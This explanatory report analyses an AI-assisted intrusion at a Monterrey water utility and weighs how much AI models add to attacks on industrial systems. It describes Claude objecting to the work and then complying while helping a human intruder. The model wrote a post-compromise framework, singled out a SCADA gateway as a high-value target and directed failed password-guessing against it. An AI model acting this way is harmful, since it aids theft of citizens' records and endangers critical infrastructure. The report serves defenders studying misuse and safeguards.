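# AI models that write exploitation frameworks and recognise SCADA gateways: misuse risk, testing and safeguards

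## What are exploitation frameworks and SCADA gateways, and why are they dual-use?

An exploitation framework is a collection of software modules, run from one program, for finding, using and extending access to computer systems. A SCADA gateway is a server or device that passes data between a plant's control system and its office computers. SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition, is the software and links that operators use to monitor and control a plant or a network of pipes. Security testers use frameworks to find weaknesses before criminals do, and utilities install gateways so that staff can read plant data at their desks. Intruders can use both. In January 2026, an intruder in the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, used a commercial AI model to write such a framework, and the model identified the utility's gateway without being asked to look for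 one.

Writing exploitation frameworks and recognising SCADA gateways are dual-use abilities, meaning that their legitimate and harmful uses involve largely the same actions. If an AI lab removed these abilities from a model, defenders would lose them too.

### From the pump to the office network

At a pumping station, a sensor measures the pressure in a water main and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the pressure that engineers want to maintain, and adjusts a valve or motor to correct any difference. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly drives pumps, valves and motors. Once engineers have loaded its instructions, it runs the local process with little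 human involvement.

A utility may have dozens of these stations across a city, so its operators use a SCADA system to monitor and control them remotely. A control server at a central site polls the PLCs by radio, telephone line, fibre or satellite, perhaps every five seconds or every minute, stores the readings and displays them on the operators' screens. Operators can also send a new set point back to a distant station. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques, describes the control server as software that typically runs on a modern server operating system such as Windows Server and uses industrial protocols to communicate with the PLCs, so the machine it runs on is a fairly ordinary computer.

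The systems described so far are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Information technology (IT) covers office systems such as email, billing and customer records. An IT department can reboot a faulty server, while a plant may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. NIST says IT components typically last three to five years and OT components 10 to 15, sometimes longer. Plants may therefore run operating systems that vendors no longer patch, on devices that may lack encryption, error logging or password protection. IT security gives most weight to the confidentiality and integrity of data, but in a plant safety comes first, and NIST treats any security measure that impairs it as unacceptable. As a result, known weaknesses go unfixed for longer in OT, and nobody can probe a plant's systems as freely as an office's.

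For a long time, isolation made up for some of this. Early OT ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware with few outside connections. Cheap standard networking changed that, and operators had good reasons to connect. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* lists real-time analytics, predictive maintenance and remote monitoring among the benefits. A water utility also has to report on water quality and bill its customers. *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives a sample list of a water utility's assets that includes reporting tools, compliance data and business analytics alongside tank sensors and chemical dosing equipment.

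### What the gateway does for an operator and for an intruder

The gateway carries that data across. According to MITRE's *Data Gateway* entry, such a device may translate between incompatible protocols, convert one type of network link to another, combine readings from many devices into one format, and copy data streams to a second destination.

Engineers use "gateway" for devices at different levels of an industrial network, which matters when reading incident reports. *Lost in Translation*, a study by the security vendor Trend Micro, covers protocol gateways, which sit low in the network, between control systems and machinery. If one fails, operators can no longer monitor the equipment and may be unable to send it commands. The Monterrey gateway sat higher up. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, the industrial security company that analysed the intrusion, describes a product called vNode that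 connected OT systems to the office network and let users monitor and control industrial infrastructure through an internal web page.

A gateway is convenient for an operator and can become necessary. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Reference Architecture* describes data gateways as often critical to passing on control or monitoring data. A gateway is also useful to an intruder who has only reached the office network, because it is one of the few machines there with a connection to the plant.

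An intruder who reaches a gateway does not yet control the pumps behind it. A gateway that only sends readings outward gives an intruder information about the plant, whereas one that also accepts commands may offer a route to the equipment. If the crossing point between the office and plant networks is poorly protected, an intruder may need only a single password to get from one to the other. NIST recommends a buffer network with firewalls between the two, and separate accounts for each side. NCSC advises operators to let connections start only from inside the OT network, and to make outside users such as vendors go through an intermediary system that relays and monitors their access. A well-designed crossing point also gives defenders a good place to watch for intruders.

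### What an exploitation framework contains

A framework's modules usually store results in the same way, so a module that lists the machines on a network, for instance, can pass its list to one that checks each machine for a known weakness. The best-known framework is probably Metasploit, an open-source project that penetration testers have used for about two decades.

Testers have practical reasons to prefer established frameworks. Many other people have run the modules, so a tester has a fair idea of what they will do to a client's machines and how to clean up afterwards. After fixing a fault, the client can run the same module again to check the fix. Testers can also spend their time on the client's network instead of writing tools. Predictability matters even more near industrial equipment, where NIST warns that indiscriminate use of IT security practices may disrupt availability and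 timing. Untried code from an AI model is a poor choice there, though an intruder who does not care about breaking things has less reason to avoid it.

In the Monterrey framework, for example, Dragos lists modules for mapping the network, collecting credentials, querying Active Directory (Microsoft's directory of an organisation's users and computers), reading databases, gaining higher privileges, extracting information from cloud services and automating movement between machines. All of these modules were based on publicly available techniques.

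These modules are for use after a break-in. Code that gains entry has to exploit a particular weakness, such as a flaw in one version of an exposed program, and the vendor can often patch it. Post-compromise code starts from a machine or account that the intruder already controls. Much of it uses functions available to the network's ordinary users and administrators, such as looking up computers in a directory or connecting to a database. Its author needs to adapt it to an unfamiliar network, by reading errors and revising the script, more than to discover anything new. Tight permissions and good monitoring help more against this code than patches do. A model can therefore write a large exploitation framework without finding a new way to break in.

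Four terms come up constantly in accounts of intrusions:

- **Reconnaissance** is the gathering of information about a target's systems, people and defences, before a break-in or during one.
- **Lateral movement** is the step from one compromised machine to others, including, where the separation is weak, from the office network into OT.
- **Command and control** is the channel through which an intruder sends instructions to compromised machines and receives the results, which, as Dragos notes in its guide to attack techniques, may travel inside ordinary web traffic to avoid detection.
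- **Password spraying**, as MITRE's *Password Spraying* entry defines it, means trying one common password, or a short list of them, against many accounts, so that no single account locks after repeated failures.

Reports on Monterrey use the last term more loosely, for an automated run of guesses against one login page.

### The same work on both sides

CISA urges every OT operator to keep an asset inventory, because an organisation without one does not know what it has to protect. Its guide gives high priority to 14 fields, including each device's role, manufacturer, model, network address, communication protocols, open ports and user accounts. According to CISA, manufacturer and model help identify known vulnerabilities, open ports show how exposed a device is, and hostnames may reveal a device's function. Because recording ports and services takes a lot of time, CISA advises owners to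 begin with devices that communicate beyond the OT perimeter or with SCADA equipment over a wide area network.

An intruder doing reconnaissance wants most of the same fields for the same reasons, and would sensibly start with the same devices because an outsider can reach those first. CISA then advises owners to check the inventory against public lists of known vulnerabilities and to map likely attack patterns, which is close to what an intruder does when choosing a target.

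A penetration test goes further because it includes the attack. The organisation hires people to break in, move through its network and report how far they got. Until they write that report, they may run the same modules as an intruder, in the same order and against the same machine. NIST lists consultants who perform penetration tests of OT among the intended readers of its guide.

What separates the two sides in each pair is mostly a set of facts about people and agreements:

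| Fact | Inventory or reconnaissance | Penetration test or intrusion | What appears in a model's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The owner assigns staff to the survey; the intruder has no permission | The owner agrees targets and dates with the tester; the intruder has no agreement | The user's claim, or a pasted document that the model cannot confirm with the owner |
| Ownership | The owner surveys its own equipment; the intruder surveys someone else's | Usually neither the tester nor the intruder owns the systems | Company names in files and hostnames, without proof of the user's connection to them |
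| Intent | The owner wants to protect and maintain equipment; the intruder wants a target | The tester wants to report weaknesses; the intruder wants to profit from them or do damage | What the user states, and what the run of requests suggests |

Ownership does not distinguish the second pair, because a hired tester and an intruder are both outsiders to the network. The difference is the owner's permission, which is agreed outside the conversation. A model can compare an address with a list of permitted targets if the user supplies one, but it cannot tell from the text alone whether the owner approved the list.

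A user's conduct offers some evidence of whether their work is legitimate. A utility's engineer can usually supply maintenance records, internal asset numbers and the physical location of a pump, and CISA recommends that owners inspect their equipment in person as well as survey the network. An intruder has only what the network reveals. Legitimate testers also have little reason to copy large numbers of citizens' records. But honest users do not always fit this pattern. A contractor may have nothing except a network scan, and some tests are covert because the client wants to learn whether its own defenders will notice. A lab can also look beyond a single conversation, using account histories and misuse classifiers (automated systems that detect signs of prohibited use).

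A dual-use capability may help one side more than the other. An engineer who has run a plant for ten years does not need a model to explain what the gateway is, but an intruder from outside the industry may. A small utility with no inventory of its equipment and no OT specialist could also gain a good deal from the same explanation, and CISA's advice seems meant mostly for such utilities.

### Writing the software, recognising the system, damaging the plant

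Writing attack software, recognising an industrial system and causing a physical effect are three different abilities, though discussion of AI and industrial attacks often conflates them. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* collects several recent cases that show how large the gaps between them can be. The article is a news report on the security company Kaspersky's review of industrial attacks in the second quarter of 2026.

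ZionSiphon is malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The component that spreads it by USB drive works, so its developers had some programming skill. But the check that should confirm a target contains a logic error that makes the malware self-destruct instead. The function that should raise chlorine levels and maximise flow and pressure only adds text to a configuration file. The developers knew what sort of plant they wanted to harm and roughly how, but could not turn that into a working attack.

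At an Israeli food producer, an intruder changed valve settings on a refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, according to the article, but this attack depended on knowing that liquid carbon dioxide would destroy the compressors. An older sabotage tool called fast16, with core components from 2005, reflects much more advanced knowledge of this kind. It corrupts the results of engineering simulations, and one of its triggers is a material density that uranium or plutonium reaches when compressed before a nuclear implosion.

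An intruder who recognises a SCADA gateway in a list of servers learns where a plant's network may begin, but not which valve matters or what will happen when it opens. In Help Net Security's food plant example, the scarce ingredient was refrigeration engineering, which recognising a gateway does not require. The article's examples therefore do not support its conclusion that a model able to recognise a gateway and explain its significance supplies "exactly the ingredient" whose absence has kept such attacks rare. Such a model could still help an intruder notice a plant they would otherwise have missed, but this help is different from engineering knowledge and probably much easier to supply.

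Some physical effects also take more knowledge to cause than others. In another case from the same campaign as the food plant attack, the attacker wiped a controller's configuration. This can stop work, but it takes far less understanding of the process than destroying a compressor. Intruders whom US agencies believe to be affiliated with Iran have used vendors' legitimate configuration software to connect to exposed PLCs in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector, and have altered the data on operators' screens, all without an exploit. Lasting damage is harder to cause, because water utilities may have emergency shutdown systems and NIST advises operators to design plants so that staff can fall back to manual operation. An attacker seeking such damage has to understand both the pumps and these protections.

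## What did AI models do in the Monterrey water utility intrusion?

In the Monterrey intrusion, Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work under a person's direction. It mapped the utility's office network, wrote the intruder's tools, revised them when they failed, and identified the gateway to the industrial systems as a target. OpenAI's GPT models turned the collected data into structured reports in Spanish. Attempts to log in to the gateway failed, and investigators found no evidence that the intruder reached the plant's control systems.

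Nearly all of this information comes from two security companies, Gambit Security and Dragos. Gambit, an Israeli start-up, found the intruder's records and published its first findings in late February 2026 and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions*. Gambit asked Dragos to examine the water utility, and Dragos published its analysis in May.

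### A campaign for records

The utility was one victim of a larger campaign. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), one person broke into nine government bodies in Mexico between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit's February list of victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility.

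The intruder mostly wanted data about people. Gambit put the theft at 150 gigabytes, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so if the number is right, it must include companies, dead taxpayers or duplicates. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Claims Journal that the intruder kept asking Claude where else government identities might be stored, and that some of the break-ins may have been opportunistic. It is therefore less surprising that someone with no apparent interest in pumps got into a water company, which holds customer records like any other utility.

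Gambit's researchers were testing new ways to observe hackers online when they came across publicly accessible evidence of recent attacks, including long conversations between an attacker and Claude. Check Point Research says the material came from servers the attacker controlled. It covered 34 sessions, in which the attacker sent 1,088 prompts and the AI ran 5,317 commands in response, or about five per prompt.

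Published counts of the victims range from six to twelve. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* counts six government entities in the nine days from 27 December to 4 January. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data*, based on the early findings, gives at least ten agencies, including a financial institution. Gambit's technical report gives nine, and Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* gives eleven government organisations plus the utility. Different periods and definitions probably explain much of the variation. For example, Dragos counts the utility separately, while Gambit's February list included it among the government bodies. That difference does not explain why Dragos has more government victims than Gambit, so nine is best treated as Gambit's count rather than a settled total.

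### Who did what

The intruder worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which runs in a computer's command line. Claude Code sends the user's instruction to the model and runs the commands in the model's reply, whereas a chatbot can only suggest commands for someone to copy. Claude Code then returns the results to the model, which can try something else if a command fails, so one instruction can set off several commands. Trend Micro found that the intruder had connected Claude Code to victims' internal networks, so that its commands ran on their machines.

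According to Trend Micro, the intruder made a folder for each victim and had the agent record what it had done and learned. In later sessions, the agent could read these notes and continue unfinished work. The notes were useful because the campaign involved 34 sessions and many victims, and a model does not otherwise remember the details of a network between sessions.

Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. This figure is a poor measure of who made the decisions, because a model that checks fifty machines one by one adds fifty commands to the total, while the person who chose the network may add none.

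GPT-4.1 worked less directly with the victims' machines, taking data the intruder had harvested from servers and returning structured assessments. Check Point Research says the intruder used these assessments to set tasks for new Claude sessions. Simpson described thousands of reports containing ready-to-execute plans that named the next internal targets and the credentials to use. In its first account, Gambit also said the intruder turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems, asking, for example, how to move through a network and how likely the operation was to be detected.

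OpenAI disputed part of this account, telling Claims Journal in February that it had identified the attacker's attempts to use its models in violation of its policies and that its tools had refused to comply. That is hard to reconcile with the thousands of finished reports. Perhaps OpenAI meant requests that were openly about hacking, while a request to summarise a server's configuration looked like ordinary administration. OpenAI also made the statement before Gambit's technical report described GPT-4.1's role in detail.

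Claude at first objected that the work was malicious but later complied. An Anthropic representative said Claude continued to refuse some requests during the campaign.

Trend Micro, which read conversations between the intruder and the AI agent, says the intruder used the agent mainly as an assistant, supervised it, and interrupted to correct it. Those conversations describe break-ins up to 4 January, so they may not cover the work at the water utility. But they make it unlikely that Claude carried out the campaign against Mexico's government unsupervised.

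### How Claude built the framework

Dragos describes a 17,000-line Python program with 49 modules as the intrusion's central post-compromise framework, and says Claude wrote all of it. Claude also named it "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". OSINT normally stands for open-source intelligence, the collection of information from public sources, which doesn't describe a program that works inside other people's networks. The "v9.0" may not mean there were earlier versions, since a model can give a first draft any version number.

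Most of the framework's functions, listed in the previous section, collect information, and the rest extend the intruder's access. The results of one function help with another. For example, a directory shows which accounts have wide permissions, and credentials for one of those accounts may give access to more machines.

Claude built the framework piece by piece during the intrusion. When a module failed on a victim's network, Claude received the results and revised the code. It also added new functions as they were needed. Dragos saw the same pattern in a separate command-and-control program, which went from a basic controller using web traffic to what Dragos considers production quality within two days. Dragos estimates that Claude reduced days or weeks of tool development to hours. How much this helped the intruder depends on what they could have done without Claude, which the next section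 considers.

SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* describes Claude continuously refining the script in response to the attacker's feedback. Cyber Security News reports that Claude wrote the script "on its own", which is true only in that no human wrote the code.

The framework's 17,000 lines are also a weak measure of what it can do. Trend Micro examined a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder continued access to a machine) from the same campaign and judged that AI had probably helped to write it. The signs included long explanatory comments, notes on changes between revisions, and emoji in the program's messages. If Claude wrote the framework in a similar style, a fair part of it may be comments. The speed of the work impressed Dragos more than its sophistication.

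### One script or two?

Accounts of Gambit's report describe what looks like a different program, a 17,550-line Python script that sent data from 305 servers to GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports. Taken together, the two companies' accounts could mean that the intruder had two very large AI-related scripts, one for attacking and one for analysis.

The scripts that Dragos and Gambit describe are almost certainly the same script, or two versions of it. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* calls Gambit's script BACKUPOSINT.py, as does SC Media, relaying Hackread. Both scripts are in Python, and their lengths differ by about 3%. Dragos may have rounded down, or the two companies may have counted different copies of a program that Claude kept changing.

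The two descriptions are also consistent. A program that collects information from many machines needs some way to interpret it, such as sending it to GPT-4.1. Dragos focused on what the script could do inside a network, while Gambit focused on how the intruder combined two AI models. The list of seven kinds of function on Dragos's blog does not mention GPT-4.1, but so short a list cannot describe all 49 modules. Only comparing the files would show whether the copies are identical.

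The 305 servers were not in Monterrey. SOCRadar, a security company, identifies them as internal servers of the SAT, Mexico's federal tax authority. The 2,597 reports, about eight or nine for each server, are therefore evidence of how the intruder analysed the tax authority's network. Dragos does say that GPT models processed data and wrote structured Spanish output in the intrusion it studied, so the intruder may have used the same method at the utility on a smaller scale. Most of the well-known numbers, however, describe other victims or the whole campaign:

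| Figure | What it counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,088 prompts, 5,317 commands, 34 sessions | The attacker's instructions to Claude Code and the commands it ran in response | The whole campaign |
| About 75% | Claude Code's share of remote commands on government computers | The whole campaign |
| 305 servers, 2,597 reports | Machines whose data went to GPT-4.1, and the reports it produced | The tax authority |
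| More than 350 artefacts | Recovered items, mostly AI-written scripts, that Dragos analysed | Dragos's study of the water utility |
| Two rounds | Automated attempts to log in to the gateway | The water utility |

### How Claude came to flag the gateway

After breaking into the utility's office network in January, the intruder told Claude to gather intelligence across it. Claude surveyed the network and found a server running vNode, the gateway product described in the previous section, along with a platform for managing SCADA and internet-connected industrial devices. It identified vNode as a link towards the plant, classed it as a high-value target because of its importance to critical national infrastructure, and recommended that the intruder prioritise it. According to SecurityWeek, the intruder had not specifically asked Claude to look for operational technology.

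Claude most likely mentioned the gateway because a request to gather intelligence on a network is, in effect, also a request to say what on it is important. vNode is a commercial product with public documentation, and Claude could consult such documentation, as it did later in the intrusion. A language model trained on a lot of technical text would also be likely to associate SCADA with critical infrastructure, which would make a gateway at a water company stand out. A human penetration tester with some industrial experience would probably have mentioned it too.

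The intruder apparently lacked that experience. Jay Deen, the Dragos analyst who wrote up the case, told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that the AI had identified the industrial systems and begun developing plausible ways in "without prior ICS/OT specific context" (ICS means industrial control systems). Dragos says the AI identified them within hours of the intruder gaining access to the office network, and that mapping such an environment by hand usually takes much longer.

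Dragos also writes that Claude identified the gateway "independently", meaning that nobody had told it to look for industrial systems. The word does not imply that Claude had its own plan to attack a water supply or had stopped working for the intruder. The task was open-ended, and Claude took it further than the intruder had specified. This is still a misuse problem, because a person who never intended to attack a plant may learn that one is within reach.

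The evidence for the identification is good. Dragos reproduces a logged response in which Claude names the vNode web interface as the most promising next step, as Cyber Security News shows. The claim that nobody prompted it is a little harder to establish, because one logged reply cannot prove what was missing from the earlier conversation. An outsider has to trust that Dragos had all the relevant prompts and read them correctly.

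### What happened at the login page

The gateway's web interface was protected by a single password. Claude identified this as a good opportunity, researched the product, compiled lists of possible passwords and directed two automated rounds of guesses, all of which failed. The intruder then went back to stealing data elsewhere. SecurityWeek reports that Dragos found no sign that the intruder had accessed any control system or been able to see the utility's industrial operations.

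Claude therefore identified the server correctly but overestimated the chance of getting into it. Dragos also overstates that chance when it writes that the AI helped to develop "a viable access pathway" to the industrial systems. Nobody got through, so the pathway was at best plausible. If a login guess had succeeded, the consequences would have depended on what the gateway allowed a logged-in user to do. Dragos says the platform offered control as well as monitoring, so the attempt was serious even though it failed.

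Some coverage wrongly reported the failed login as a successful attack. The headline of Daily AI Bites' *THE INVISIBLE WAR* (2026) said Claude had "autonomously hacked" the utility's SCADA system, but the login attempts failed and Claude was working for a human intruder. Small Wars Journal (2026) made a subtler mistake when it wrote that the attackers had used AI to pivot from IT access to OT infrastructure. In security, pivoting means using one compromised system to get into another, and the intruder never got into the OT infrastructure.

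Other errors are about basic facts. Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* dates the intrusion to late 2024 and says Dragos attributes it to a group called Bauxite Limeade. Dragos dates it to January 2026, says the adversary is unknown, and found no overlap with any group it already tracked.

### How reliable the accounts are

The best evidence is the conversations, scripts and commands that the intruder carelessly left on their own server. These are more useful than a reconstruction from a victim's damaged machines because they show what the attacker asked for as well as what happened. They also allow researchers outside the AI companies to check the account. When Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese-linked espionage campaign had used Claude Code, it published no technical indicators that others could look for,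 and Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed the account.

Trend Micro, which had been following the campaign separately, provides some outside confirmation of the Mexican case. It found an exposed server holding attack data and conversations with Claude, compared this material with the technical indicators in a published report on the breaches, and concluded that the same group was responsible. Trend Micro may have seen some of the same files as Gambit, so its findings are not entirely independent evidence of what happened on the victims' networks. But they make it very unlikely that Gambit invented its account or badly misread the evidence.

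Anthropic's response also supports Gambit's claims. The company can see its users' conversations, and after investigating, it banned the accounts involved and acknowledged that the attacker had got past Claude's safeguards. It had little reason to admit this if it was untrue. OpenAI also confirmed that the attacker had used accounts on its service, but denied that its models had complied.

The news reports repeat the same two investigations, so their agreement on the main points is much weaker evidence than their number suggests. Hackread, TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'* and Live Science all rely on Gambit, while SecurityWeek and WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, an alert from the water sector's information-sharing body, rely on Dragos.

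Both companies also have a commercial interest in the case. Gambit released its findings on the same day that it announced $61 million in funding, and its post on the case, *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), reads as an argument for a particular kind of security spending. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, and concludes from the case that operators who rely only on prevention need such monitoring as well. That may be good advice, but Monterrey is a weak example of it, because a password, one of the simplest preventive controls, kept the intruder out of the gateway.

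Dragos's statements are more credible where they work against its interest. It sells protection for industrial plants and could have gained from a frightening story, but it says that the models supplied no new industrial attack techniques, that the login attempts failed, and that it does not currently see AI independently attacking infrastructure in real intrusions. I mostly accept its description of events but am more cautious about words such as "viable".

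Several of the named victims deny being breached. The electoral institute said it had not identified any unauthorised access in recent months, and the state government of Jalisco said that only federal networks were affected. SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claims. The electoral institute may have missed a breach, so only Jalisco's statement directly contradicts Gambit. Even then, information about a state's residents can be stored on a federal server, so Gambit could be right that the intruder took the data but wrong about whose network it came from. Until the victims publish their own findings, the list of victims and the volume of stolen records are less certain than the account of how the intruder used the models.

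The intruder's identity is also unknown. Gambit describes a single operator and does not believe a foreign government was involved, while Live Science refers to a small group. The only behavioural clue SecurityWeek mentions is the consistent use of Spanish. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, has since described AI-assisted intrusions at Mexican ministries and water utilities, but does not clearly attribute them to the same person.

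The most important evidence missing from the water utility case is the utility's own. Its representatives did not immediately comment when Gambit's findings came out in February, and the evidence Dragos describes is mostly the intruder's scripts. If Claude Code had logged in to the gateway, the recovered material would probably include the commands that followed. But about a quarter of the campaign's remote commands did not go through Claude Code, and the intruder could have tried to log in to the gateway by hand. The utility's access logs would be the best way to rule that out.

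## How much do these abilities add to what an attacker could already do?

AI models save intruders time, let less skilled people attempt more, and can point out a plant that an intruder was not looking for. There is much less evidence that they help anyone damage the plant. The techniques Claude used in Monterrey were already public, and neither Dragos nor the US agencies that have since warned about AI-written attack scripts describe a model supplying the engineering knowledge to break a machine.

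Researchers use the term "uplift" for the ability a model adds, and they measure it against what a person could already do without the model. An intruder without Claude still has search engines, published exploits and tools such as Metasploit.

### Speed, scale and attention

Speed is the clearest uplift in the Monterrey case, but it is easy to exaggerate. Dragos's estimate that Claude cut tool development from days or weeks to hours assumes that the intruder would otherwise have written the tools by hand. They might well have downloaded existing tools instead, in which case Claude mainly saved them the work of adapting those tools to an unfamiliar network. Faster work still hurts defenders because, as Dragos points out, it leaves them less time between a breach of the office network and the first attempt on the plant.

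A model also lets one person handle more systems. Dragos found that the intruder copied data from several IT systems at the same time. An ordinary script could have collected the tax authority's server data, but without GPT-4.1's reports, one person would probably have left most of it unread.

Besides speeding up work an intruder has already decided to do, a model can change what they decide to do by pointing out a target they weren't looking for. The intruder here wanted records, and Claude told them that the network also contained a route towards the plant. A search engine could have explained vNode, but the intruder first needed a reason to look it up.

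### What a novice can do with a model

The best evidence on skill comes from two studies by the research institute RAND, which reached very different results. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 157 people that ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not. Each group contained novices and people with more technical experience. Participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that make up a whole operation.

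The models made little measurable difference. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI, compared with 5 points higher for technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of the completion results and both speed results were statistically insignificant, so chance could explain them. The speed figures cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the true gain could be larger.

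Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI did more to give people enough basic skill or motivation to carry on than to improve their work at every step. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times.

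In the second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the person overseeing the agent did little except deal with hung processes.

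This is a large change in a few months, but the comparison has limits. RAND compared the agent with novices and technical users, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity, but not with experts. It also did not test a new group of novices using Claude Code, so the claim that novices can now do this is inferred from how simple the prompts were. That inference is reasonable, although RAND accepts that some people would struggle to install the software. The later study also used newer models and replaced the chatbot with an agent, and RAND's results do not show which change mattered more.

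The targets had weaknesses for the participants to find, and nobody was defending them. Real defenders may notice an intruder and shut them out, and they can use AI too. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders. They also saw one model build on progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. If a company cleans up only part of a break-in, the next intruder's agent may be able to build on what is left.

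Other evidence suggests that skilled people gain more than beginners. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. The teams with AI may have differed from the others to begin with, so the contest is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But RAND's finding that novices gained more was mostly not statistically significant, so neither result settles who gains more. The Monterrey intruder was probably not a complete beginner, since Trend Micro saw them interrupt and correct the agent.

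### Does "nothing novel" mean "little added risk"?

Dragos judges that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" but make OT more visible to intruders who are already inside an office network. A model can still increase what an intruder is able to do without providing anything novel, for example by supplying facts from a public manual that the intruder has never read. This fits Dragos's own account, in which the intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of OT until Claude supplied it.

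A calculation with invented figures shows how much recognising a gateway can matter, even if a model gives no other help. Suppose that intruders break into 1,000 office networks, 20% of which have a gateway within reach. Half of the intruders who recognise the gateway try to get into it, and 2% of those who try succeed. If the share of intruders who recognise the gateway rises from 10% without a model to 80% with one, the expected number of gateways breached rises from 0.2 to 1.6.

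| | 10% recognise the gateway | 80% recognise the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with a reachable gateway | 200 | 200 |
| Intruders who recognise it | 20 | 160 |
| Intruders who try it | 10 | 80 |
| Expected breaches if 2% succeed | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Expected breaches if better passwords halve that to 1% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A model can add substantial risk without doing anything novel. Expected breaches rise from one in every 5,000 intrusions to one in every 625, even though attackers have no new techniques and are no better at guessing passwords.

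Better passwords halve the number of breaches in both columns, but they do not cancel the effect of the model. To bring breaches back down to 0.2 with 80% recognition, operators would have to cut the success rate from 2% to 0.25%. Configuring gateways to refuse all logins from the office network is more effective, because intruders there could not log in even if they recognised the gateway. If models also let the same people break into 2,000 networks instead of 1,000, the number of breaches rises from 1.6 to 3.2.

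The calculation probably overstates the increase in one respect, because it gives everyone who tries the gateway the same chance of success. The 20 intruders who would have recognised it unaided probably know more about industrial systems than the other 140. If only 0.5% of attempts by those 140 succeed, they add 0.35 breaches, bringing the total to 0.55. That is a little under three times the original figure, instead of eight times. The real percentages are unknown, and the recognition rate would be the most useful one to measure.

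A breach here also means only that someone has logged in to the gateway. The main dispute is over what they can do next.

### The case for limited concern

Sceptics can argue that AI helps much more with the parts of an industrial attack that were already easy than with the hard part.

Finding industrial equipment and getting into it has been easy for years. Help Net Security reports that the network company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated attempts to read data from industrial devices between September and November 2025, aimed at 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter article that collects official US figures, describes a campaign in 2023, before Claude Code existed, in which a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 controllers of one make, at least 34 of them at water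 and wastewater systems. In 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic cybersecurity requirements. Its examples included default passwords and single logins that a whole staff shared.

More recent cases fit the same pattern. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity Q2 2026* (2026) describes five attacks on control systems and mentions AI in none of them. In one, intruders changed the readings on fuel tank gauges at US petrol stations. Anyone could reach the gauges online without a password. In another, a student in Taiwan stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by imitating a radio whose settings had apparently not changed in 19 years. Kaspersky thinks organisations that neglect security, mostly for lack of money, are hit worst,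 and that small water utilities are especially exposed.

Causing serious damage is harder than gaining access. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a review of published research, describes many recent attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Its main example of clumsiness is ZionSiphon, the faulty water-plant malware, but the attack on the Israeli food producer surprised Kaspersky because the intruders understood the equipment so well. If most attackers cannot turn access into serious damage, a model that gives more of them access may cause more nuisance than harm.

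Plants also have defences that work even if an intruder gets in. In March 2026, staff at a water plant in Minot, North Dakota, found ransomware on its SCADA system. They worked manually for about 16 hours, and the city said the water supply stayed safe throughout. Sweden's civil defence minister said a thermal power plant's built-in protections had defeated an attempt to disrupt it in 2025.

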